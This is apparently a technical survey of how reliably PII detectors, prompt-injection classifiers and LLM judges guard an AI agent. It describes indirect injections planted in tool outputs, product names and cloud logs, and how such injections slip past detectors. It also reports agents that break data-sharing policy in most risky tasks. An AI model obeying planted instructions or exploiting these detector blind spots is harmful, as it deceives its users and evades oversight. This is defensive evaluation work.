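Production pipelines often combine patterns, named-entity recognition and classifiers (*Safer Reasoning Traces*, 2026). The standard open-source example is Presidio, which Microsoft originally developed. It uses regular expressions for emails, web and IP addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and driver's licences, and a spaCy model for people, locations, and national, religious or political groups (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, 2026). Administrators can add their own patterns, and Zhou and colleagues added three, for schools, course numbers and grade levels.

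Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "Hi olive, we refunded the card ending 4327 and will confirm to olive@example.com." Presidio's email pattern finds the address, but four digits are too few to match any card pattern. Presidio relies on spaCy to find the name, and small changes in capitalization or punctuation can affect the result. In examples that Zhou and colleagues constructed from real failures, Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not when the comma was missing.

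The patterns tend instead to flag too much. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, MathEd-PII, from 1,000 online mathematics lessons. Presidio found 74.7% of the personal data in it, but its precision was only 0.254, so about three in four flags were wrong. It flagged 3,386 harmless expressions as dates, which made up 78% of its false alarms, probably because a fraction such as 4/12 looks like a date. The benchmark contained only three real dates. By the paper's counts, switching off date detection would have raised precision to about 0.60 and lost at most those three. A shop whose messages are full of prices, sizes and order numbers could check whether switching off one type of detection would help in the same way.

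Prompted language models had far better precision on these lessons, up to 0.934 for Claude 4.5 Opus, with recall of 0.730. Most of the gain came from switching to a language model, although Zhou and colleagues credit prompts that take account of the mathematics. On F1, which combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.818 with a basic prompt and 0.821 with one that marked the mathematical passages. The researchers never had the unredacted lessons, so they used a language model, under human review, to decide which redactions were genuine and fill the gaps with invented details. This may somewhat favour language models in the comparison.

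### Why Presidio scores 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.14 on another

Three other studies tested Presidio in the same year. Vats and colleagues generated 13,427 records in 25 languages, covering 51 types of personal data, and tested detectors on 1,000 of the records. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets into one with 48 types. Zafar and Nowaczyk filled templates with invented details to make 100 tidy English texts and 560 untidy ones, with typos, slang, abbreviations or missing punctuation.

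| Test | What counts as a hit | Presidio's F1 | Best other system's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and Nowaczyk, tidy text | Right type, any overlap | 0.818 | 0.921 (Qwen2.5-3B) |
| Zafar and Nowaczyk, untidy text | Right type, any overlap | 0.762 | 0.848 (Qwen2.5-3B) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Match with the labelled span | 0.379 | 0.821 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Vats and colleagues | Right type, any overlap | 0.195 | 0.636 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
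| Jha | Right type, exact span | 0.139 | 0.088 (SpanMarker BERT) |

Label definitions explain much of this spread. In Jha's test set, 873 of the 3,383 items are terms from company accounts, such as revenue, which aren't personal data and which Presidio doesn't look for. The "person" type includes gender, height and eye colour. Names are labelled PERSON in some sources and NAME in others, and Jha keeps these as separate types, so a detector can find a name and still be marked wrong. Zafar and Nowaczyk avoided such mismatches by scoring each tool only on types it fully supports, which is fairer to the tool but doesn't show which types it never looks for.

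Some of Jha's zeros probably come from the scoring. Jha gives Presidio 0 for IP addresses and lists them as "not covered", but Presidio has a pattern for them and found every one in both of Zafar and Nowaczyk's sets. Jha also attributes the 0.046 score of a model called Piiranha to narrow training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because nearly a quarter of the merged records come from the dataset its developers trained it on. The 0.139 figure is therefore weak evidence about Presidio's accuracy.

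Exact-span scoring lowers results further. If the label covers "12 3rd St." and the detector marks "12 3rd St", it counts both a miss and a false alarm. On the benchmark of Vats and colleagues, exact scoring lowers Privacy Filter's F1 from 0.512 to 0.171, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 0.636 to 0.602. The right scoring rule depends on how the check uses the detection. A check that blocks emails only needs to detect that an address is present, but one that masks addresses fails if it leaves the house number visible. Zafar and Nowaczyk acknowledge that their overlap rule gives an optimistic picture of redaction.

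Benchmark results also depend on whether the invented numbers pass their checksums. Presidio rejects a card number that fails the Luhn formula, so a dataset of random digits will make it look worse than it is. Vats and colleagues required valid checksums, and a sample card number that Zafar and Nowaczyk print passes the formula, but one that Hsu and Berlin print from AI4Privacy, a widely used synthetic dataset, fails it. Presidio found none of the 23 card details in Jha's test set, which draws partly on the same AI4Privacy series, but Jha doesn't report how many of the numbers were valid. Rejecting invalid numbers can also miss real disclosures, because a customer who mistypes one digit has still disclosed most of a card number.

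Detectors also miss more personal data in untidy text. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's tests, Presidio's recall on locations fell from 0.725 to 0.457, and on card numbers from 0.900 to 0.700, often because of odd spacing. Its recall on Social Security numbers stayed at 1.000. Qwen found every card number in the tidy texts but only 54.3% in the untidy ones, where it often labelled them as Social Security numbers. The drop for locations may be exaggerated, since the software that filled the templates generates fictional town names, such as "Salaston", that no model has been trained on.

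### Sensitive details and partial mentions

Vats and colleagues also measured recall separately for a group of high-sensitivity categories: religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, criminal record, health and date of birth. GLiNER, one of the five tools they compared, takes category names as input along with the text.

| Detector | Method | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span | Recall on high-sensitivity data |
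|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and named-entity recognition | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Model that receives category names | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | Token classifier | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted language model | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

Presidio misses 93% of the most damaging personal data. A diagnosis, for example, has no fixed format to match, and spaCy has no category for it. Privacy Filter's score of 0.57 is less impressive than it looks because much of it comes from broad account and identity labels. The filter still has trouble with categories such as religion. The language models did best, though Vats and colleagues caution that generated text may state such facts more plainly than people do.

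People often give only part of an identifier, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 23% of complete mentions but only 2% of partial ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of partial mentions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. All five tools were also tested on disguised mentions, but low recall there is harder to interpret because the group includes text already replaced with "[NAME]", and missing a placeholder doesn't disclose personal data.

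### Privacy Filter's 96% and 59%

In its announcement of Privacy Filter, OpenAI reports an F1 of 96% on a benchmark called PII-Masking-300k, with precision of 94% and recall of 98%. A month later, Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, measured 0.587 on 100 synthetic documents that come with the model. (They report precision of 0.619 and recall of 0.627, which would give an F1 of 0.623, so 0.587 may be an average over documents.)

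Both figures can be right. OpenAI's 96% is a token-level score, and the model card gives 0.926 for exact spans. OpenAI also excluded benchmark categories with no counterpart in the model. Sadani and Kumar tested the filter on invoices, payslips, bank statements, and tax and insurance forms from six locales. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, and addresses in languages other than English were the largest group of misses. These documents are closer to a shop's records than most benchmark text is, but 100 documents from seven templates are too few to establish how accurate the filter is on business paperwork.

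OpenAI's own tests show a similar drop on SPY, a set of synthetic medical and legal questions, where the filter's F1 was 0.545. SPY labels only the details of the person asking, so every other name the filter found counted as an error, and precision was 0.414. After the filter was trained on a tenth of SPY's training examples, its F1 rose to 0.962, mostly because it had learned SPY's definition of personal data.

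A shop could gain more from labelling its own emails than from comparing published scores. Uppala's *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested the filter without further training on 32 datasets in 14 languages. An older model, XLM-RoBERTa, outperformed it after training on about 100 examples of non-English customer support, 500 of general English text or 1,000 of medical text.

In another of OpenAI's tests, the filter found 86% of personal data when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the value, but only 58% without any such clue. For phone numbers, recall fell from 92% to 32%. This matters particularly for tool results, because a tool like `query_db` may return values without their column names. Sending the column names to the detector along with the values should help, although OpenAI didn't test that format. Recall also falls as the distance between the clue and the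 value grows, for example when a user gives an account number a nickname and reveals the number much later under that nickname.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

F1 gives little idea of how a detector would behave on ordinary traffic, most of which contains no personal data. Hsu and Berlin, at Cisco, therefore set thresholds using 100,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection. For each detector and category, they chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations without that category of data. They then measured recall at those thresholds on two synthetic benchmarks, AI4Privacy and Nemotron.

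Such a strict limit makes sense because personal data is rare in these chats. By their labels, phone numbers appear in 0.41% of the conversations. At that rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 79%. With a 1% false-positive rate, precision would drop to 27%. False alarms would also add up over the many calls in one task.

Under this limit, all the tools found at least 98% of email addresses. Privacy Filter found 95% of the phone numbers in AI4Privacy and 87% of those in Nemotron. NVIDIA's version of GLiNER, which NVIDIA trained on Nemotron's training portion, found 99.7% of the card numbers in Nemotron but only 68.5% of those in AI4Privacy. Hsu and Berlin's own, much smaller model found 99.7% in Nemotron and 97.6% in AI4Privacy.

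These figures use labels that Hsu and Berlin produced with GPT-5 Mini, following written definitions of each category. With the benchmark's original labels, their model's recall on Social Security numbers in AI4Privacy drops from 92% to 24%, although its output is the same. The original labels include many numbers that nothing in the text identifies. For example, AI4Privacy labels a code as a passport number in a sentence that just reminds someone to bring it. In the five categories with the most disagreement, 54% of the examples labeled in both sets contained a word naming the category, compared with 0.24% of those labeled only in the original set.

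The new labels are better than the original ones but not neutral. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed AI4Privacy cases and favored the new labels in 68% and 72% of them. But Hsu and Berlin used the same definitions to train their detector and to grade it. The detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels, and still did in 9 of 14 under the original ones.

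### Blocking, masking or substituting

When a detector flags personal data, the check can block the call, mask the data or replace it with a plausible false value. Suppose an assistant looks up order 5127 to email the customer a confirmation, and the database returns the customer's name, email address and home address.

| Response | What the agent can still do | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
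| Block the result | Nothing that needs the order's details | The whole lookup fails |
| Mask the values | Discuss the order, but not write to the customer | One useful value is missing |
| Substitute false values | Carry on as if nothing had happened | The agent acts on a false value |

None of these responses helps with data that the detector misses. Sadani and Kumar compared placeholders with two kinds of substitute. In all three cases, 24.9% of the personal details got through, because all three used the same detector and it had missed them.

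Masking is usually the least disruptive choice, but it can remove facts that the task depends on. In the example in OpenAI's announcement, Privacy Filter correctly masks the sender's phone number and email address, but it also masks a product's launch date and a project file number. An agent given the masked message could not say when the launch is. The two people in the message both become "[PRIVATE_PERSON]", so the agent also couldn't tell who wrote to whom. Numbered placeholders would fix that, provided the numbering stays the same throughout a conversation. *CAMP* (2026), a paper on masking in long conversations, lists Presidio and three research systems as working on one turn at a time.

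Substitution keeps text natural, which is useful for training data. Sadani and Kumar's name recogniser scored 0.960 on unaltered text when trained on original documents, 0.656 when trained on documents with random false values, and 0.000 when trained on documents with placeholders. For an agent that acts, substitution is riskier than masking. If the shop's assistant receives an invented email address, it will send the confirmation to that address, which might belong to a stranger. The software could keep a private table of replacements and restore the real address just before `send_email` runs, but changing a call after a policy engine has approved it creates another problem.

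A better approach is to mask only what the task doesn't need. *PII-Bench* (2025) separately tests finding all the personal data in a request and deciding which of it is needed to answer. In the shop, this could mean masking the home address but keeping the email address. *CAMP* cites PAPILLON, in which a local language model filters each request before a remote model receives it. This cut leakage from 100% to 7.5% while keeping the quality of the answers.

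### Disclosures that no text scan can recognise

Even a perfect detector of personal data can't determine whether a disclosure is wrong. The shop may send order 5127's delivery address to the customer who placed the order, but not to anyone else. If the same email goes to that customer and to someone else, a check that examines only the text must return the same result for both, so one result will be wrong.

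In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) study such cases at the software company Atlassian. They define a policy-invisible violation as an action that the user requested and that looks appropriate but breaks a rule because of facts the agent can't see. In one example, a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, harmlessly named "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may read. In other cases the recipient has left the company, or the agent combines a confidential report it read earlier with a document meant for a partner.

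The PhantomPolicy benchmark has 60 risky tasks and 60 safe ones. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, instructed to be fast and proactive, each violated policy in 54 to 59 of the risky tasks. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced the overall violation rate from 95% to 41%, but rates ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The models still lacked information about which file or person each rule applied to.

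Wu and Gong then ran a simple data-loss-prevention check, which scans content for signs of confidential material. It looked for sums of money, small percentages, and words such as "salary", "pricing" and "breach". Its precision was 96%, but it caught only 40% of the violations, and its accuracy was 68.8%. Wu and Gong don't present it as equivalent to commercial products, and it has no patterns for names or identity numbers, so the 40% doesn't estimate how well Presidio would do. A stronger scanner would probably catch more violations, but not those where only the recipient or the history makes the disclosure wrong.

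Their alternative, Sentinel, uses a graph of the organisation's people, documents and projects that also records who may receive what. It logs every document the agent reads during a session. When the agent tries to send something, Sentinel links each of those documents to the recipient in a temporary copy of the graph. It then checks seven rules, such as whether the recipient is still active and whether each document may go to that person. Its accuracy was 93.0%, and it caught 267 of 304 violations. It raised five false alarms, the same number as the text scan. Because it treats everything the agent has read as possible content of the next message, it could raise many more false alarms in long sessions, where an agent reads dozens of documents and uses only a few.

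The shop can easily copy parts of this approach. For example, it can look up the address on an order and reject any confirmation that would go elsewhere. This check is exact as long as the database is right. Rules that depend on what the agent read earlier need a memory of the session, which a stateless gateway such as Databricks's doesn't have.

Sentinel's accuracy also depends on complete records, which Wu and Gong supplied because they wrote the benchmark, the graph and the rules. In a separate test on the 60 risky cases, removing a tenth of the entries at random reduced average recall from 100% to 87%, and removing half reduced it to 52%. Removing only the labels for how widely each person or document may share information reduced recall to 40%.

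## How reliable are small classifiers that screen tool outputs for prompt injection?

Small classifiers vary widely in reliability, and public benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a given one will work. Some catch most standard injections while flagging almost no harmless tool outputs, but others flag nearly everything or miss nearly everything. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them on the outputs of simulated agent tools. At their default settings, they flagged between 0% and 93% of harmless outputs. When Liu allowed each one to flag only 1% of harmless outputs, the classifiers caught between 0.5% and 82% of the injections on one agent benchmark and between 3% and 100% on another. They tend to work best on text that resembles their training data.

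### From a tool output to a score

These classifiers look for indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a delivery note that the shop's `query_db` tool returns. Most are encoders, language models that turn text into numbers instead of writing a reply. Developers fine-tune a general-purpose encoder by training it further on texts labelled as injected or harmless. Fourteen of Liu's fifteen detectors have fewer than 600 million parameters, which makes them small enough for a company to run on every tool output.

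The model card of Sheltron, a detector with 68 million parameters, shows how a text gets its score. The software splits the text into tokens and adds markers for its role, its source and whether it is trusted. The encoder processes all of this and returns a number z for the presence of an attack. The software then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)),

where T is a constant, fitted on separate data, that brings the scores closer to true probabilities. If z is 0, p is 0.5, and larger values of z bring p closer to 1. The software flags the text if p is at least 0.5. The model can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, so a longer text goes through in overlapping windows and the highest score counts. This helps to catch a short injection in a long document, but it also gives a long harmless document more chances to cause a false alarm.

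Deployments respond differently when a detector flags a tool output. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up in which Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 checks each new tool response separately. If it flags a response, the software replaces the whole response with a notice that the data was omitted because of an injection. In the shop, the agent would lose the customer's name and order details along with the delivery note. Other deployments stop the task and ask a person. Liu counts the task as blocked in both cases, even if the detector flags only one of the task's tool outputs.

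### Replaying tool calls without a model

Liu counted false alarms on harmless tool outputs from two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates email, travel, banking and Slack, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran these calls directly, with no language model and no attack in the data, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

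Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the one in the clean run. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo reformats long text when it writes an output, so the search labelled every output containing one particular attack as harmless. Labelling errors like this make correct detections count as false alarms.

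AgentDojo includes attacks. τ-bench has none, so Liu added instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. The third test, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and coding answers with inserted instructions. People usually consult this kind of benchmark when choosing a detector. Liu also ran two small general-purpose language models as judges.

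| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
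| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The first three columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The detection columns use the threshold at which the detector flags 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

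### The "Password updated" message

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a record whose only field reads "Password updated." PIGuard gives this output the highest possible score, 1.00. If the software drops flagged outputs, the task fails even though there is no attacker and the message contains no instruction.

One false alarm is enough to block an AgentDojo task, and a task has three or four outputs on average, so ProtectAI v2 wrongly flags 30.1% of the outputs but blocks 69.1% of the tasks. Its low false-positive rates on ordinary prose, 0.5% for web pages and 1.2% for emails, don't predict this. However, detectors rank fairly similarly by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A shop can easily measure the false-positive rate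 on its own tools by recording the outputs of known harmless calls and counting how many the detector flags.

Tests with running agents also show that they complete far fewer tasks when these classifiers screen tool outputs. In *ActGuard* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4o-mini completed 46.67% of the tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark when there were no attacks and no defence. It completed 16.67% with PIGuard and 1.67% with ProtectAI's detector. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adding PIGuard reduced DeepSeek-v4-Pro's task completion on AgentDojo from 89.5% to 54.4%. This drop is smaller than Liu's block rate of 59.8% would lead one to expect, probably because an agent can sometimes finish a task without the blocked output.

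At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the injected AgentDojo outputs in Liu's main test and flags 20.0% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms to 1% also cuts detection to 2.1%, because many harmless outputs score about as high as the injected ones. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) had the same problem with three classifiers that they trained on prompts. One had an F1 above 0.98 on its own test data but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security topics. No threshold gave any of the three both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on those prompts. They chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so the one-third rate isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic.

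### Why the best detector changes with the benchmark

PIGuard ranks first of fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen, the rank correlation between these two benchmarks is 0.01. Between the two agent benchmarks it is only 0.28, and Prismor and Sheltron nearly swap ranks. None of the correlations for detection is statistically significant, but with only fifteen detectors a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach significance, so the results don't show that the rankings are unrelated.

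The detection rates on AgentDojo are also less precise than they look. Liu reports 585 harmless outputs for this test, but they appear to be 195 different outputs, each counted once for each of three attack templates. With a 1% limit on false alarms, a detector can flag only one of the 195, so its threshold depends on the two or three harmless outputs that happen to score highest. One of the two judges, for example, has a detection rate of 55.3% with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. This imprecision is too small to explain the gap between PIGuard's 2.1% and Horizon-Labs's 82.2%, but it could well explain the order of the detectors between 60% and 75%. The τ-bench figures are more precise because the limit there allows fifteen false alarms.

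### What the training data explains

In 2025, Mozilla.ai's comparison *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* recommended PIGuard based on its results on the BIPIA benchmark, where it caught 96% of the injected emails and 94% of the injected tables. However, the harmless examples were chat prompts rather than clean emails or tables, so a detector could score well just by distinguishing emails and tables from chat prompts. Even so, PIGuard's published precision implies that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

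Liu then searched PIGuard's published training data for word-for-word copies of BIPIA material and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including whole emails and tables with and without attacks. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data contains 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half, but none of the attacks in the test half. Liu used only test-half attacks for the 95.1% result, so PIGuard had not memorised them. The test was still very close to what PIGuard had trained on, because both halves come from the same generator and the attacks appear in the same kinds of text.

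PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only in short prompts with a median length of 178 characters. Liu had put all 62 into product names in τ-bench, where PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with a new one. Training on the attack's wording gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. With only nine new attacks, the comparison could miss a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

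Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained partly on five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no BIPIA attack, AgentDojo template or InjecAgent instruction in any of the five. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrases.

Liu concludes that the form of the training texts determines where a detector works. The comparison between detectors supports this only moderately, because they also differ in size, age and underlying model, and only two of the fifteen have enough disclosed training data for such a search. Sheltron and Prompt Guard 2 are also exceptions. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo injections. Prompt Guard 2 did well on both agent benchmarks, although its model card mentions no such training.

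The strongest support comes from an experiment that kept the same model and changed its training. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested PIGuard on ordinary injections and on injections that stay dormant until a later trigger. Its F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.94 after one pass through training examples of the same kind. The test examples were separate from the training examples but came from the same collection, so the improvement may not carry over to other data.

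Detectors that work in other ways have similar trouble with new data:

- Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text. For one model, AUC was 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts and 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models.
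- Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that score the complete record of an agent's tool calls. One had an AUC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it on AgentDojo. After training on another benchmark, none of their detectors did better than chance on AgentDojo (0.47 to 0.52).
- Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested a method that measures how a model divides its attention between the user's task and outside data. On AgentDojo's long, structured outputs, it was close to chance for most model families. Trained classifiers did better if they had data from the setting where they would run.

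One reason for these failures is that a classifier can learn to recognise where a text comes from. In Fomin's collection, eleven datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label their texts correctly just by recognising the dataset. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a subtler version of this problem. Developers often take their harmless examples from other moments in the same attacked conversations, so a classifier can rely on a text's position, length or format instead of the injection itself. In tests on clean counterparts and look-alikes, classifiers trained this way flagged most harmless cases. Better training examples helped, including for a classifier that works only on text.

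Some developers disclose overlap between their training and test data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports overlap for four of its test sets, with lower bounds ranging from 3.2% to 27.1%. The overlap was largest for a set of Russian injections, on which the detector's recall was 0.999.

### Markup, field names and source labels

Formatting alone can cause many of the false alarms. Liu found that the README files PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links. Removing the markup cut its false-positive rate on READMEs from 24.6% to 5.6%. On AgentDojo outputs, giving PIGuard only the values, without the field names, cut the rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while detection stayed at about 74%.

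For Sheltron, the label for a text's source matters even more. When Liu labelled the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", false positives fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. A programmer who leaves the label generic could easily conclude that the detector is useless.

Older work on false alarms focused on vocabulary. *InjecGuard* (2024) traced them to trigger words that are much more common in attacks than in harmless text. It introduced NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing such words, and a training method to reduce these false alarms. Liu's tests, in which InjecGuard's released model gives the same scores as PIGuard, suggest that a detector trained this way can still react badly to unfamiliar formatting.

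Cleaning up the format takes little effort, but it doesn't make a poor detector good. With field names removed and false positives held to 1%, PIGuard caught 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. Removing field names can also make personal data harder to detect, so the shop may have to send the same database row to its two detectors in different forms.

### Telling the detector what the user asked for

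A small classifier usually receives only the tool output. Liu's two judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also received the user's request, and classified whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the two agent benchmarks. Llama cannot have memorised AgentDojo's attacks, because its training data ends before that benchmark's release.

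The judges did worse than the best small classifiers and needed more compute, since each has at least seven billion parameters. However, Liu tried only one wording of the question, and the judges are small by current standards. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports error rates below 1% on AgentDojo for larger prompted models.

Liu also gave Sheltron the user's request, which it can accept in a separate part of its input. Detection on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and false positives on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may not have trained it for it.

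### Attack goals that most detectors miss

BIPIA also sorts injections by the attacker's goal. The hardest kind to detect is an instruction to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these, and Meta's older Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%. No other method caught more than 20%.

Results for other goals were uneven. Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that change how the model answers the user's own question, for example by reversing the text, but 16% of one group of attacks on code. The Qwen judge caught 61% of that code group and 1% of the injections that change answers. The wording of Liu's question may partly explain the 1% result, because the question was about extra actions and tasks, and an assistant that reverses its answer is still doing what the user asked.

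For the shop, an unwanted refund is worse than an irrelevant paragraph in an email, and all of AgentDojo's attacks aim at actions like the refund. But some attacks use false data rather than instructions to mislead an agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 on 108 such attacks, and the classifier flagged none of them.

### Conflicting results and detectors that Liu could not test

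The same paper reports that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 34.9% of AgentDojo's ordinary injections (326 of 935). Liu reports 69.4%, and Fomin reports 37.3% for indirect injections from other datasets, with 0.4% false positives. Different thresholds probably explain some of the gap. Prompt Guard 2 flags very few harmless outputs at its default threshold, so allowing 1% false positives may mean lowering the threshold, which raises detection. A company that uses the default will probably get a detection rate closer to the lower figures.

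Language also affects reliability. *AgentShield* (2026) tested two detectors on 284 attacks and 177 harmless prompts in several languages. ProtectAI's detector flagged nearly every text in Kurdish or Arabic, and Prompt Guard 2 missed almost every attack regardless of language. A shop whose customers write in Arabic can't rely on English benchmark results.

Liu's own figures come from simulated tools with tidy records. Real web pages and long documents are messier, and format matters so much that the error rates on them will differ. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test, which favours the detectors. The attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would lower its detection rate.

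Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested two closed commercial detectors, a type Liu did not test. Shah placed 32 attacks in cloud logs, the records that a debugging agent reads to find out why a program failed. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open detector from ProtectAI each flagged one attack, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. However, the detectors flagged the same attack texts when Shah removed the log format around them, which fits Liu's finding that a familiar attack is easy to miss in unfamiliar surroundings. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail doesn't inspect tool results. Shah's test is small and uses handwritten attacks, and the vendors may have changed their products since April 2026.

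## How reliable is a language model as the judge of a prompt or an action?

An LLM judge is fairly reliable when the harm is visible in the text it reads, but much less so when the harm depends on who asked for the action. In one set of tests, Meta's safety model Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of hand-picked policy violations but only 54% of the goals that attackers plant in an agent's data, with a false-positive rate of about 10% in both cases. Telling the judge where an instruction came from can help a lot, but it made no difference for the smallest model tested.

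### A trained safety model or a general model with a prompt

Some developers train a language model only for safety checks. They label prompts and replies according to a fixed list of harms, such as violence or hate speech, and train the model to output "safe" or "unsafe". *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Llama Guard models and later ones such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard this way. Such a model can also name the category of harm.

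Other developers take a general-purpose model and state the rule in a prompt. Ray, whose proofs about counters appear earlier in this report, prompted models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely a proposed action is to violate a safety, security, privacy, authorisation or financial-control policy. An administrator can put any rule in such a prompt, even one about refunds that isn't on any list of harms, and can change it without retraining the model.

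*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its own safety training. Llama Guard 4 detected between 69% and 73% of them when it checked both the prompt and the reply. A system built on a prompted general model, GPT-4.1 mini, detected 93% to 94%, but this system could also look up known jailbreaks in a library that it updates from public collections and research papers. The test prompts came from public collections too, so some may closely resemble entries in the library, which would inflate that system's detection rate.

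### From a verdict to a decision

The software needs a score to apply a threshold. A trained safety model gives a probability to each possible next word, so the software can use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. Lek and colleagues flag a text if the score exceeds 0.5.

With a general model, the software has to find a number in the reply. Ray takes the first whole number from 0 to 100, divides it by 100 and blocks the action if the result is at or above the threshold. If the reply contains no usable number, the score is 0.5, which blocks the action at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. An administrator who raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to reduce false alarms would therefore also switch the check from failing closed to failing open.

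Moving the decision threshold of a trained safety model can change few decisions because the model's scores often jump close to 0 or 1. Lek and colleagues showed several models prompts a few words at a time. The estimated probability of harm often jumped from low to nearly 1 at a phrase such as "credit card details", even when the rest of the sentence made the request harmless.

Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, turns the question round. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and computes

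s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

A positive score means "unsafe". Every word contributes to the score, so a single phrase has less influence. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 8.8 percentage points, compared with 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard model.

### Four tests of the same judges

Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, of which 97 were user tasks and 35 were goals that attackers plant. The measure was again AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, so even the best would score a random user task above a random attack goal about one time in seven.

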